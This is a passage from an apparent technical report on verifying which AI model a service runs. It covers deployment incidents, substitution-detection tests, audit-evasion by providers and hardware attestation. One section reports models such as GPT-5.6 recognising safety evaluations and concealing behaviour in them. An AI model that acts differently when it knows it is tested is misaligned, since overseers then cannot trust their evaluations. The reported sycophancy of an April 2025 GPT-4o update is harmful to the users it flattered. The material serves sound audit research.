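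Musk gave a somewhat different account a few days later. He wrote that he had spent several hours trying to fix Grok with the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage" at the foundation model level (Maginative, 2025). Both accounts can be true, because the weights made such replies possible and the prompt made them much more likely. An auditor would therefore have had to test the two together.

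xAI's published prompts could have given inspectors a reference to compare with the live prompt. But the programmer Simon Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, pointed out that the line about political correctness was missing from the published history, which xAI updated by hand. Anyone who hashed the published prompt would have been checking a file that Grok wasn't using. Timing matters too. An inspector who read the live prompt once a month, at a random time, would have had about a 2 percent chance of catching a change that lasted 16 hours.

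Grok's web search caused another problem that month. When users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it had none, so it searched the web and found the MechaHitler meme. xAI changed the prompt again to stop this, according to the company's statement in Willison (2025). The weights, the prompt and the search tool could all have matched their reference hashes, because the change was in the web content Grok searched.

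### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI changed the weights when it updated GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, agreed with their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI traced this to several changes that had each looked beneficial. One change rewarded the model during training for answers that users had given a thumbs-up. OpenAI thinks that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

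OpenAI tried to limit the damage late on Sunday 27 April by changing the system prompt. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. Within a week, "GPT-4o" had run on the earlier weights, the new weights, and the new weights with a revised prompt. During both the rollout and the rollback, two users could ask the same question at the same moment and reach different models, so an inspector who confirmed one user's version would not have confirmed everyone's. This also happens at other times, because OpenAI tests promising new versions on a small number of users before launch.

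A hash could have revealed the switch, but certifying the new weights would not have prevented the problem. The updated model did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway, a decision the company later called wrong. Its release process had no test for sycophancy. An outside auditor using the same tests would probably have approved the update too.

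### Faults in serving Claude

Anthropic runs its Claude models on three kinds of chip, made by Amazon, Nvidia and Google, and aims for equivalent answers from all of them, but it fell short of this aim in August and early September 2025. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) summarises the company's technical report, and Anthropic's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), gives some of the dates.

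| Fault | Models and dates | Could a hash have revealed it? |
|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | Sonnet 4, 5 August to 4 September | No, because each server could have had exactly the software meant for it |
| A wrong setting on servers with Google's chips disrupted the choice of tokens | Opus 4 and 4.1, 25 to 28 August; Sonnet 4, 25 August to 2 September | Yes, if the list included that setting |
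| A compiler bug disrupted the step that finds the highest-scoring tokens | Haiku 3.5, for almost two weeks | Only that the code had changed, not that the compiler had made it faulty |

The routing fault at first affected about 0.8 percent of requests to Sonnet 4. After Anthropic changed how it spread work between servers, the fault affected 16 percent in the worst hour. At the lower rate, an auditor would have needed about 370 independent requests for a 95 percent chance that at least one went to the wrong servers, and would then have had to notice that the answer was worse. Anthropic itself took weeks to find the causes. It said it never lowers quality because of demand or server load, but its customers had no way to confirm this.

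Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes that made Claude Code, the company's programming agent, worse in spring 2026 without any fault in the model or the servers. On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model works on a problem before answering. On 26 March it introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had once been idle for over an hour, which made Claude seem forgetful. On 16 April it added an instruction to the system prompt to keep final answers to 100 words or fewer unless the task needed more. Weeks of internal tests had found no harm from the instruction, but a later test showed a 3 percent drop in performance. Anthropic had reversed or repaired all three changes by 20 April.

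None of this affected the API, the interface that customers' own programs use to access the model. An auditor testing Claude through the API would have found nothing wrong, even while Claude Code users were getting worse results from the same weights. An audit certificate should therefore name the product as well as the model.

### A list of permitted versions

Requiring every component to stay fixed would be impractical, because providers have good reasons to change prompts and settings. A regulator could instead list the permitted combinations, much as the Election Assistance Commission's certified versions include approved small changes. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) call such a list a deployment contract in *CertClaim*. They tested Qwen3.5-27B, a model whose weights Alibaba has published, as a programming agent in nine permitted configurations with different reasoning modes, system prompts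 and numerical formats. They also tested three altered sets of weights: a 4-bit version, one edited in a way meant to leave its behaviour unchanged, and one that no longer refused harmful requests.

Three of the permitted configurations changed the agent's behaviour more than any of the altered weights did. On a standardised scale, their median distances from the default ranged from 4.6 to 13.5, compared with 1.7 to 3.1 for the altered weights. This is good evidence that a hash of the weights alone is not enough to identify a version. But the scale measures how differently the agent behaves on programming tasks, not how dangerous it is. A model whose refusals have been removed may write ordinary code as before and still help someone who asks for a weapon.

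Lu and colleagues put 8-bit versions on the permitted list but counted the 4-bit version as a substitute, even though it was an official release. A hash can distinguish these files, but someone still has to decide which ones customers and regulators should accept.

### The tested and released versions of Llama 4 and o3

Published test scores can also belong to a version the public never gets. When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The score ranked second on the site, but Meta attributed it in the small print to an "experimental chat version". Willison first reported the ranking as the released model's in *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, then added a correction.

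LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that its Maverick entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Meta had disclosed the difference, but in a phrase that even a careful reader missed. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, in which the experimental version tended to give longer answers with more formatting and emoticons (The Decoder, 2025). It also said that it would test the downloadable version, and it then changed its rules. Since anyone can download Maverick's weights, LMArena could have required a hash of them with the entry and run the model itself to confirm that the entry used them.

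The second case concerns ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles that most people find easy and that AI models then found hard. In December 2024, OpenAI let the organisation behind the test, ARC Prize, try a preview of its o3 model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives a score of 75.7 percent with six samples per puzzle and 87.5 percent with 1,024 samples, which took about 172 times as much computing. OpenAI released o3 the following April. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports these results for the released model:

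| Version | Setting | Score on ARC-AGI-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Preview, December 2024 | Six samples per puzzle | 75.7% |
| Preview, December 2024 | 1,024 samples per puzzle | 87.5% |
| Released, April 2025 | Low reasoning effort | 41% |
| Released, April 2025 | Medium reasoning effort | 53% |

The released o3 failed to answer seven of the 100 puzzles at medium effort, and ARC Prize marked those as wrong. Leaving them out would raise the score only to 57 percent. At high effort the model answered 37 puzzles, too few for a fair score.

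OpenAI confirmed that the released o3 was a different model from the December preview and was adapted for chat and other products. It also confirmed that the preview had used more computing power than customers could get. Because both the weights and the settings changed, the scores don't show how much each contributed to the difference. Settings do matter, because the released model gained 12 points when only its reasoning effort changed. OpenAI had also trained the preview on 75 percent of the test's public training puzzles. Both versions were called o3, so a customer who relied on the December scores would have expected far more than the released model delivered.

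### What safety evaluators received

Safety evaluators often test a model before release, while the developer is still working on it. They receive a checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved at some point in training. The *Scope of testing* section of OpenAI's safety report on its o1 model lists both a near-final checkpoint and the version released on 5 December 2024. OpenAI decided that its earlier tests for severe risks still applied, because further training had improved only the model's formatting and its ability to follow instructions. The decision resembles an engineering change order for a voting machine, except that no outside laboratory had to endorse it.

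Evaluators' access still varied in 2026. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI models can do, received the final checkpoint of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version, apparently one without the usual safeguards. Testing a version that the public won't get is useful because it shows what the model could do if the safeguards failed, but it can't show whether they work. METR also needed OpenAI's approval to publish its findings.

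Apollo Research's *Scheming research* describes tests of a "representative final checkpoint" of GPT-5.5, which was released in April 2026. Testing a representative example makes sense for cars, since no two are physically identical, but software can be copied exactly. The developer could therefore give the evaluator the checkpoint's hash and later publish the hash of the released weights. Matching hashes would show that the tested checkpoint was the one released.

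OpenAI said that it had fixed a weakness in GPT-5.5's protections against misuse for cyberattacks, and that its own testers had confirmed the final configuration blocked every serious method they knew of. But the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, couldn't properly test that configuration, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), which concluded that the public had only OpenAI's word that the safeguards worked. That conclusion is fair, though the institute's earlier tests could still be good evidence of what the model can do, provided that the weights stayed the same.

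Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators often receive limited access, limited information and little time. Sharing hashes would be an easy way to give evaluators more information, because hashes identify the weights without revealing them. But an evaluator who can use a model only through an API can't compute the hash and has to trust the developer to report the right one.

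### Models that recognise a test

Even if every component matched, the model might behave differently in use than it did in the audit. Its answers depend on its input, and test questions can look different from ordinary requests, for example because they describe a contrived situation or an obviously fictional company. Volkswagen's engineers had to write software that recognised an emissions test, but a language model may learn to recognise tests during training without anyone intending it. Nobody can find where it does this by reading the weights like source code.

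In May 2026 Apollo Research reported that Meta's Muse Spark had the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had observed, meaning that the model often recognised that it was being tested. Callahan (2026), in *GPT-5.6 Can Game Its Safety Evaluations. The Government Cleared It Anyway*, reported that Apollo, METR and the UK institute had all found evidence of GPT-5.6 reasoning about safety tests and concealing its behaviour in them. Callahan argued that this undermines government checks that assume a model will behave in use as it did in the test. However, Apollo found no evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming (secretly working against its developers or users) than the comparison models. Both findings can be true, because a model can recognise a test and behave just as well outside it. But good behaviour is weaker evidence when the model knows it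 is being tested, which also limits how reassuring Apollo's result is. Auditors could get better evidence by comparing test results with records of the model's behaviour in ordinary use, if the provider shares them.

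## Testing from outside which AI model a service is running

Customers of an AI service can only send questions and read the answers; they can't hash its weights or read its system prompt. Asking the service which model it runs proves little, because a provider can use the system prompt to make any model give any name.

A single answer can't identify a version, so auditors compare many. They put the same questions to the service and to a reference copy they trust to be the right version, then measure how much the two sets of answers differ. Statisticians call this a two-sample test. Even two sets from the same version will differ a little, so the auditors have to work out how large a difference chance could produce.

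### Measuring the distance between two sets of answers

A common measure of this distance is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. It uses a rule, called a kernel, that scores how similar two answers are. If the service runs the reference version, an answer from the service should be as similar to a reference answer, on average, as two reference answers are to each other. If it runs something else, pairs from the same source will be more alike than mixed pairs. The squared distance is

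MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

where x and x′ are answers from the reference copy, y and y′ are answers from the service, k is the similarity score, and E means the average over all such pairs.

Suppose the auditors ask for the name of a colour. The reference copy returns "blue" 60 percent of the time and "red" 40 percent, while the service returns "blue" 80 percent of the time and "red" 20 percent. The kernel scores a pair of answers 1 if they are the same and 0 otherwise. Two answers from the reference copy match 52 percent of the time, two from the service match 68 percent, and one from each match 56 percent. MMD² is therefore 0.52 + 0.68 − 2 × 0.56 = 0.08.

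To check whether chance could explain the distance, the auditors can pool all the answers to each question, split them at random into two new sets and recalculate the distance, repeating this perhaps 1,000 times. If only ten of the shuffles give a distance at least as large as the original, the p-value is about 0.01, meaning that identical versions would produce a distance that large about 1 percent of the time. The auditors decide in advance how small the p-value must be for them to flag a service. This threshold is the false-alarm rate they accept. The test's power is its chance of detecting a different version.

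### The 2024 audit of Llama services

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) used MMD to check companies that sell access to Meta's Llama models. Its kernel counts the positions at which two answers have the same token or character. This works with few samples but can't detect every difference. If one version answers AA half the time and BB the other half, and another splits its answers equally between AB and BA, both letters are equally common in each position. The MMD is then zero, even though the two versions never give the same answer.

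The researchers first tried the test on models they had altered themselves. They collected an average of ten continuations of each of 25 Wikipedia excerpts. With a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, the test's median power (its chance of detecting a real change) was 77.4 percent against quantised or watermarked versions (watermarking adds a hidden statistical pattern to the output). The test was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. It usually detected a model that had received brief extra training on computer code, even though the excerpts were unrelated to code.

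"Model Equality Testing: Which Model Is This API Serving?" tested 31 endpoints in summer 2024, each a Llama model offered by one of nine companies. An endpoint passed if its answers were consistent with those produced by Meta's weights at either 32-bit or 16-bit precision. Eleven of the 31, or 35 percent, failed. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

A failed test doesn't reveal what the company changed. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was, so Perplexity may have been running a different model. Its answers also seemed less varied than the reference copy's, which a different sampling setting could cause. Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses his role and states that no provider saw the results before publication. Since the weights and the test code are public, anyone can repeat the audit.

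### When a provider swaps only some of the answers

A provider could save money with less risk of detection by sending only a fraction *p* of requests to a cheaper model. Compared with sending every request there, this multiplies the distance between the service and the reference copy by *p*, and the squared distance by *p*². In the colour example, if the provider swaps 10 percent of answers, 62 percent of the service's answers are "blue" and MMD² falls from 0.08 to 0.0008.

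The random error in the estimate of MMD² shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of answers. To detect a squared distance 100 times smaller, the auditors therefore need about 100 times as many answers:

n(p) ≈ n(1) / p²

Here n(1) is the number they need when the provider swaps everything. If that is 250, as in the Wikipedia test, the numbers are:

| Share of answers swapped | MMD² compared with full substitution | Answers needed |
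|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 250 |
| 50% | 1/4 | 1,000 |
| 25% | 1/16 | 4,000 |
| 10% | 1/100 | 25,000 |
| 1% | 1/10,000 | 2,500,000 |

At 10 percent, cost is a smaller obstacle than evasion by the provider. The Wikipedia audit cost 14 cents at the most expensive endpoint, so 100 times as many answers would cost about $14. But a provider could easily notice someone asking the same 25 questions 1,000 times each and send those requests to the genuine model. A sample that large would also reveal harmless differences, such as those caused by rounding on different chips.

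### Using token probabilities

Some services return the probability the model gave each token it chose. An auditor with a reference copy can run the same text through it and compare the probabilities. Suppose the genuine model gives a word a probability of 73 percent and a quantised version gives it 70 percent. An auditor who only counted how often the word appears would need about 1,800 answers for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, while one who compared the returned probabilities could see it in a single answer.

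The comparison must allow for small differences, because honest services also round differently. Many providers refuse to return probabilities. A provider could also invent them, but to match the reference copy it would have to run the genuine model on the text, which would cancel some of its savings.

Cai and colleagues, in their 2025 paper on model substitution, compared several kinds of test against providers that try to avoid detection. They found that MMD and similar tests on text withstood some kinds of evasion but not others, and that token probabilities gave stronger evidence where they were available. The way each test works suggests where it will fail:

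| What the provider does | Asking for the model's name | Benchmark scores | MMD on text | Token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantises the weights | Misses it | Usually miss it | Often detects it if the rounding is coarse | Detect it if the change is larger than normal rounding differences |
| Swaps 10% of answers at random | Usually misses it | Usually miss it | Needs about 100 times as many answers | Can detect single swapped answers |
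| Recognises the test questions and uses the genuine model for them | Misses it | Miss it | Misses it | Miss it |

No statistical method can repair the last row. The auditor has to ask questions that the provider can't distinguish from a customer's.

### Counting improbable answers

An auditor who has the model's weights can do without the provider's probabilities. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, run each returned answer through the claimed model and measure how surprising its tokens are. The surprise of a token is minus the natural logarithm of its probability, so it is 0.7 for a probability of one half and 6.9 for one in a thousand. Each answer gets a score:

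z = Σ(s<sub>t</sub> − H<sub>t</sub>) / √(Σσ<sub>t</sub>²)

For each token *t*, s is the actual surprise, H is the claimed model's average surprise at that point, and σ² is the variance. An answer from the claimed model should score near zero, and one from another model may score much higher.

An honest provider might use a higher temperature than the auditor expects, which would make every answer more surprising. The method therefore finds the single temperature that brings the scores of the whole batch closest to zero in total, then counts the answers that still score above 3. To set a limit on that count, Mei and colleagues ran the claimed model themselves under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations. The limit was five to eight answers out of 200, depending on the model and the type of request, and they flagged any service that exceeded it.

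When 10 percent of answers came from a substitute model, 200 requests were enough to detect the substitution at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute, claimed model and request type. A version of Gao's MMD test, calibrated on the same configurations, detected nothing in the two combinations where the researchers compared the methods. The false-alarm rate was at most 6.9 percent on each of 26 endpoints that they took to be running the claimed model, based on the providers' documents and a short test. An audit cost less than 16 cents, excluding the few minutes it needed on one GPU.

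Even when counting improbable answers, the number of requests needed still grows as 1/*p*². When a smaller model, Qwen3.8-Flash, wrote 10 percent of the answers to ordinary requests, 100 requests gave an 88 percent chance of detection. When it wrote 5 percent, reaching the same chance took 400 requests. Some answers from the claimed model also score above 3, and a larger sample contains more of them. Still, the method needs far fewer requests to begin with.

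The method can also miss a close relative of the claimed model. In one case, the substitute was Qwen3.6-27B, the release before the claimed Qwen3.8-27B, served on the developer's own platform. For long answers, the chance of detection never exceeded 7 percent, even with 400 requests and a quarter of the answers swapped. Services with 4-bit weights passed when the answers were short. In 79 to 99 percent of audits, the method flagged one provider that openly adds its own system prompt. It would be unfair to treat this as evidence that the provider swapped the model, though it does correctly indicate that the version changed.

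### Allowing for permitted configurations

Lu and colleagues proposed listing a model's permitted configurations and found that older tests often flag honest providers. They applied six existing methods to services that really were running Qwen3.5-27B. Gao's test and two others flagged the service in every audit where the provider had switched reasoning off, although the list permitted this.

A larger audit makes this problem worse. When Lu and colleagues compared honest services with only the default configuration, quadrupling the number of tasks raised the average false-alarm rate from 23.7 to 37.0 percent. The test correctly detected that the configurations behaved differently, but the auditor should not have been testing for that difference.

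Their own method, CertClaim, is for programming agents and works like this:

1. The auditor lists the permitted configurations and runs the claimed model on programming tasks in each one.
2. The auditor gives similar tasks to the service and records how it works, for example how many calls it makes and whether it tests its code before finishing. The auditor also sends separate questions designed to distinguish models.
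3. For each configuration, the auditor calculates a p-value that combines all this evidence.
4. The auditor rejects the provider's claim only if every configuration has a p-value of 5 percent or less.

A service passes if at least one permitted configuration could explain all the evidence. For example, if three permitted configurations give p-values of 0.001, 0.02 and 0.30, the service passes because its behaviour is consistent with the third. A substitute fails if the way it works fits only one configuration and its answers to the separate questions fit only another.

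Lu and colleagues tried this with 44 models, including versions of GPT and Claude, in 18 combinations of claimed model, agent program and task set. The false-alarm rate was statistically consistent with the 5 percent target in all 18. With the threshold set for 1 percent false alarms, the method detected an average of 97 percent of substitutes. It worked least well on models made by blending the claimed model's weights with those of a closely related model. When a provider sent about a quarter of its traffic to a substitute, the method detected this after one round of tasks in 71 to 100 percent of audits, depending on the claimed model.

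These results assume that an honest provider keeps to one configuration throughout the audit and that the list is complete. They also assume that the provider being audited does not recognise the questions. When the researchers let the genuine model answer half of one set of separate questions, detection of a 4-bit version fell to 15 percent. The tasks can also reveal that an audit is under way. A simple classifier trained on ten leaked audits identified at least 99.6 percent of those that used invented tasks. It identified at most 1.1 percent of those that used real problems from the same software projects that customers ask about, barely above its false-alarm rate of 1 percent, so auditors should use real problems where possible.

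### Moonshot's checks of companies that host Kimi

The Chinese company Moonshot AI publishes the weights of its Kimi models, and other companies host copies and sell access to them. After users complained that some copies were bad at calling tools such as web search, Moonshot AI began testing the hosts with its *K2 Vendor Verifier*. The verifier sends each host 4,000 requests and checks whether its copy calls tools on the same requests as the official service. The result is an F1 score, which falls when a copy misses calls or makes extra ones.

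Even repeated runs of the official service don't agree perfectly. For Kimi K2 Thinking, their agreement averaged 76 percent, with a low of 75.81 percent, so Moonshot set the passing score at 73 percent. On 15 November 2025, two of the 11 outside hosts scored below that. One of them, Chutes, scored 68.1 percent and called tools 3,657 times, compared with 1,958 for the official service. The share of tool calls in the correct format also varied among the hosts, from 83 to 100 percent.

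A host can get a low score even when it runs the genuine model. In a test described in vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, an engineer ran genuine Kimi K2 weights on vLLM, a popular program for serving models. This copy made only 218 successful tool calls, compared with 1,286 for the official service, mainly because vLLM left out the marker that tells the model to begin its reply. After the engineer and Moonshot fixed this and a second formatting fault, the copy made about 1,000 successful calls and its F1 score rose to 83.57 percent, above the 80 percent that Moonshot considers acceptable for that model. Most of the remaining errors were calls to unavailable tools, which Moonshot's service blocks with an extra component.

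Moonshot also traced many complaints to wrong sampling settings, according to Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*. Its newer set of tests first checks that a host enforces the right settings, then tests the host on images, long mathematical answers, tool calls and programming. The tests take about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each. Moonshot gives hosts early access to new models so they can find faults before customers do.

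Moonshot also sells access to Kimi, so it is testing its competitors against its own product. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.0 Methodology* describes a more independent arrangement, in which the testing company runs its own reference copy of each model. The company compares hosts on tool use, difficult questions and long documents, and gives each result a date and a 95 percent confidence interval. These scores help customers judge quality, but they are weaker evidence of a model's identity because a different model can be equally accurate.

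### Services that resell access to closed models

Some companies claim to resell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, often in countries where the developers don't offer it. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found 17 such services in the code behind 187 academic papers. If a service had swapped the model, a paper that relied on it would attribute its results to the wrong model.

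The researchers used a fingerprinting program called LLMmap to test eight models at each of three services. LLMmap sends a model a fixed set of questions and finds the model in its database whose answers are most similar. Of the 24 endpoints, 11 matched a different model from the one advertised. Three more matched the advertised model, but less closely than usual.

They also measured the methods' errors on six endpoints whose real models they knew:

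| Method | Honest endpoints flagged | Substitutes missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fingerprinting with LLMmap | 3% | 5% |
| Gao's MMD test | 4.7% | 18.7% |

At a false-alarm rate of 3 percent, 24 honest endpoints would produce fewer than one mismatch on average, so chance is a poor explanation for the 11 observed. But four of the 11 matched a larger or newer model than the customer had requested, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5 mini. A reseller would have little reason to do this on purpose. Some of the mismatches may come from careless routing, or from fingerprinting errors that didn't show up in tests on the six known endpoints.

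The fingerprint for Gemini 2.5 Flash matched at all three services, but accuracy on a set of medical questions was about 37 percent at each, compared with 84 percent at Google's own service. At one service, the model offered as GPT-4o mini had a fingerprint that matched Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that anyone can download. In a separate test, Qwen2.5-7B scored 42.9 percent on difficult science questions and the real GPT-4o mini scored 44.6 percent, so a customer who checked only those scores would probably not have noticed a difference. On competition mathematics, they scored 3.3 and 14.4 percent respectively. An auditor therefore needs to test both identity and performance, and to test performance on more than one kind of task.

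A reseller may also recognise some of the questions and pass only those to the genuine model. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) proposes calculating a p-value for each question, then combining them so that one very strong mismatch still shows in the result. If 19 questions have p-values of 0.5 and one has 0.0001, the combined p-value is about 0.002. The reseller would therefore have to recognise nearly every question to be safe from detection.

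### Testing a developer that has the only copy

All these tests need a trustworthy reference. Meta and Moonshot publish their weights, which an auditor can use as the reference, and a reseller of GPT-5 can be tested against OpenAI's own service. An auditor who wants to test OpenAI's service has nothing independent to compare it with.

The auditor could record answers from the certified version during the audit and compare them with answers from the public service later. Gao and colleagues suggest using earlier answers to detect changes in a service. But the developer can log the auditor's questions the first time and recognise them the second time. To keep the questions secret, the auditor would have to run the certified version on a computer that the developer can't monitor. The auditor would also need a recorded set of answers for every permitted configuration, or an ordinary change of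 system prompt would look like a violation.

A cooperative developer could instead let the auditor add a secret mark to the model's output. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*, put this mark in the reasoning summary, a short account of the model's reasoning that some services show beside the answer. The auditor assigns each model a secret list containing about 30 percent of all tokens, then trains a small add-on that makes the model favour those tokens in its summaries. Later, the auditor counts the listed tokens in a public summary and compares the total with what the claimed model normally produces. This check requires only the claimed model's name, the summary and the secret key.

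Zhang, Sun and colleagues tested this on four small models with 1.5 to 7 billion weights. At a false alarm rate of 1 percent, the method detected on average 99.9 percent of substituted summaries in mathematics, 100 percent in programming and 97.5 percent in general problem solving. Because it checks each summary separately, it works well against partial substitution. Among 100 summaries in general problem solving, an honest provider would trigger about one false alarm, while a provider that substituted 10 percent of them would trigger about 11 alarms.

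Quantisation was harder to detect in the smallest model, where the method flagged only 3.6 percent of programming summaries from an 8-bit version. Rewriting the summaries lowered the average detection rate for swapped models in mathematics to 79 percent. A dishonest provider could also train a cheaper model to imitate the marked summaries, and in the worst case 63 percent of the imitations passed.

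The mark is evidence only about the summary. A provider could write the answer with a cheap model and use the genuine one only for the few sentences the auditor checks. To link the answer to a particular model, the auditor needs evidence from the computer that produced the answer, such as a hardware attestation or a cryptographic proof.

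## Hardware attestation, recomputation and cryptographic proof for AI models

An auditor who has tested a closed AI model can publish the hash of its weights without revealing the weights. Each answer from the public service then needs some link to that hash. The processor that computed the answer can sign a statement of what it was running. Alternatively, someone with access to the weights can run the request again and compare the results, or the provider can supply a mathematical proof that anyone can check.

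### From the audited weights to the user's check

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an area of a processor that the hardware isolates from the rest of the computer, including its operating system and its administrator. The processor encrypts the TEE's memory and holds a private key that software can't read. A TPM signs a record of how a whole machine started, whereas a TEE can attest to one program and the data loaded with it. For an AI model, the process goes roughly like this:

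1. The provider starts a TEE from a published software image, and the processor hashes the image as it loads.
2. The software in the TEE creates an encryption key pair. The processor signs an attestation that contains the image's hash and the public key.
3. The provider checks this attestation, then encrypts the weights with the TEE's key and sends them in.
4. The software decrypts the weights, hashes them and stops if the hash is not the one in the audit record.
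5. The user's program checks the attestation with the chip maker's public key, compares the hashes with the audit record and encrypts the question for the TEE.
6. The TEE returns the answer with a second attestation that covers the hashes of the weights, the question and the answer.

Only that TEE can decrypt the question, so the provider can't pass it to a cheaper model. Unlike external tests, attestation also lets a customer check every answer. The image needs a reproducible or trusted build to establish which source code its hash corresponds to.

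### Attestable Audits

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues proposed a system that works this way in *Attestable Audits* (2025). They also run the audit itself in a TEE. The provider sends in the encrypted weights, and the auditor sends in the encrypted test questions and code. The TEE runs the test and publishes only the score, with an attestation that links it to the hashes of the weights, questions and code. The provider therefore can't train the model on the questions, and the auditor can't copy the weights. The design has six goals:

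| Goal | How the system tries to meet it |
|---|---|
| Identify the model | The attestation includes hashes of the weights and the model's code |
| Identify the audit | The attestation includes hashes of the test code and questions |
| Keep the weights and questions secret | Each party encrypts its files for the TEE |
| Let outsiders inspect the system | The software image, build scripts and attestations are public |
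| Keep nothing from one user to the next | Each session starts in a fresh TEE with empty memory |
| Link each answer to the audited model | The TEE signs the hashes of the model, question and answer, together with the audit score |

The prototype runs on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which have no GPU. Schnabl and colleagues had to use a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, and quantise its weights to 4 bits. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three standard tests, which covered general knowledge, summaries and toxic language. They then repeated the tests without a TEE, once on a similar processor and once on a GPU with 16-bit weights:

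| | TEE | Ordinary processor | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost of 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Correct answers on general knowledge | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

The TEE cost about 48 times as much as the GPU, mostly because it ran without a GPU. It cost 2.2 times as much as the ordinary processor because it needed a larger rented machine. Nvidia now builds TEE support into some of its GPUs, and Cai and colleagues measured how much it slows an H100 running Llama 3 8B. With 64 requests at once, output fell from 971 to 943 tokens per second, a loss of 2.9 percent. The loss was 15 percent with a single request, but commercial services seldom handle only one request at a time.

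Limited chip coverage is a bigger obstacle to this kind of attestation than speed. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) points out that the method doesn't extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. Anthropic also uses those chips, so it could attest only some of Claude's answers this way.

Schnabl and colleagues also use a TEE to quantise the weights and attest that the smaller version came from the full one. They suggest that the provider could then deploy the full model based on an audit of the smaller one. This argument is weak because the attestation proves only where the smaller model came from, not that the two models behave alike. In their tests, the scores of the 4-bit and 16-bit versions differed by more than seven points, though the two setups also allowed different input lengths.

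In the prototype, everyone has to trust Amazon, which designs the hardware and signs the attestations. The provider could run the audit on several makers' TEEs so users could choose which maker to trust. But every TEE would then hold the weights and test questions, and a flaw in any one could expose them.

The attestation covers only what is inside the trusted execution environment (TEE). If xAI had used attestation but kept Grok's system prompt, filters or routing outside the TEE, the signed hashes would all have matched during the "MechaHitler" episode.

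### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple has used attestation in a public service since 2024. When a request is too demanding for the AI model on an iPhone, the phone can send it to Private Cloud Compute, a group of servers with Apple's own chips. Apple records the hash of every production software image in a public, append-only log, so outsiders can detect any attempt to remove or change an entry. Before the phone sends a request, it checks the servers' attestations against the log and encrypts the request so that only servers running listed software can read it.

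The log makes it hard for Apple to secretly give one person a special version, because the phone would refuse any version that wasn't listed. Apple has promised to publish each image within 90 days of listing it, so outside researchers may find a fault up to three months late. They can inspect the images on their own Macs, and Apple offers up to $1 million for the most serious flaws. But Apple has published the source code of only some components, so researchers have to reverse-engineer much of the software from binaries.

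Apple built the system to protect users' data, not to show that an auditor had tested the model. A regulator could adapt the idea by signing the log entries of versions it has approved and requiring users' devices to check for that signature. The root of trust would still be Apple, which designs the chips, the servers and the phone that checks them.

### Physical attacks on attestation

Since 2025, university researchers have published physical attacks that broke attestation on server processors from Intel and AMD. TEE.fail, one of these papers, also showed that the failure undermines the protection on Nvidia's GPUs. These attacks can make altered software appear to be running in a genuine trusted execution environment (TEE). The researchers needed physical access to the server and control of its operating system, but their equipment cost less than $1,000.

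Intel and AMD replied that they had not designed these products to resist such physical attacks, and AMD said it planned no fix. Nvidia's paper on the H100 also puts sophisticated physical attacks out of scope, according to *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, an overview by the technology company noze.

The chip makers' position is reasonable for a customer who rents a server and worries about hackers. It is much less helpful to a regulator who suspects the provider, because a provider with its own data centre has the physical access these attacks require. Schnabl and colleagues assumed that encrypted memory would stop even physical attackers, which is no longer true of the processors in these attacks. A regulator could require providers to rent their TEEs from an independent company, or could put seals and cameras on the servers, as casinos do with slot machines.

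### Why two honest runs can differ

An auditor who has a copy of the weights doesn't need to trust the provider's hardware. The provider logs its requests and answers, and the auditor picks some of the requests at random and reruns them through the audited model on another computer. The two sets of answers often differ even when the provider used the audited model, so the auditor can't simply require them to be identical.

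Rounding causes results to differ between chips, and it can do so even on one machine. A server combines many users' requests into a batch, and its software may divide up the sums differently for a batch of five than for a batch of 50, which changes the rounding. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which Qwen3-235B answered the same question 1,000 times and produced 80 different answers, even though the software always picked the highest-scoring token.

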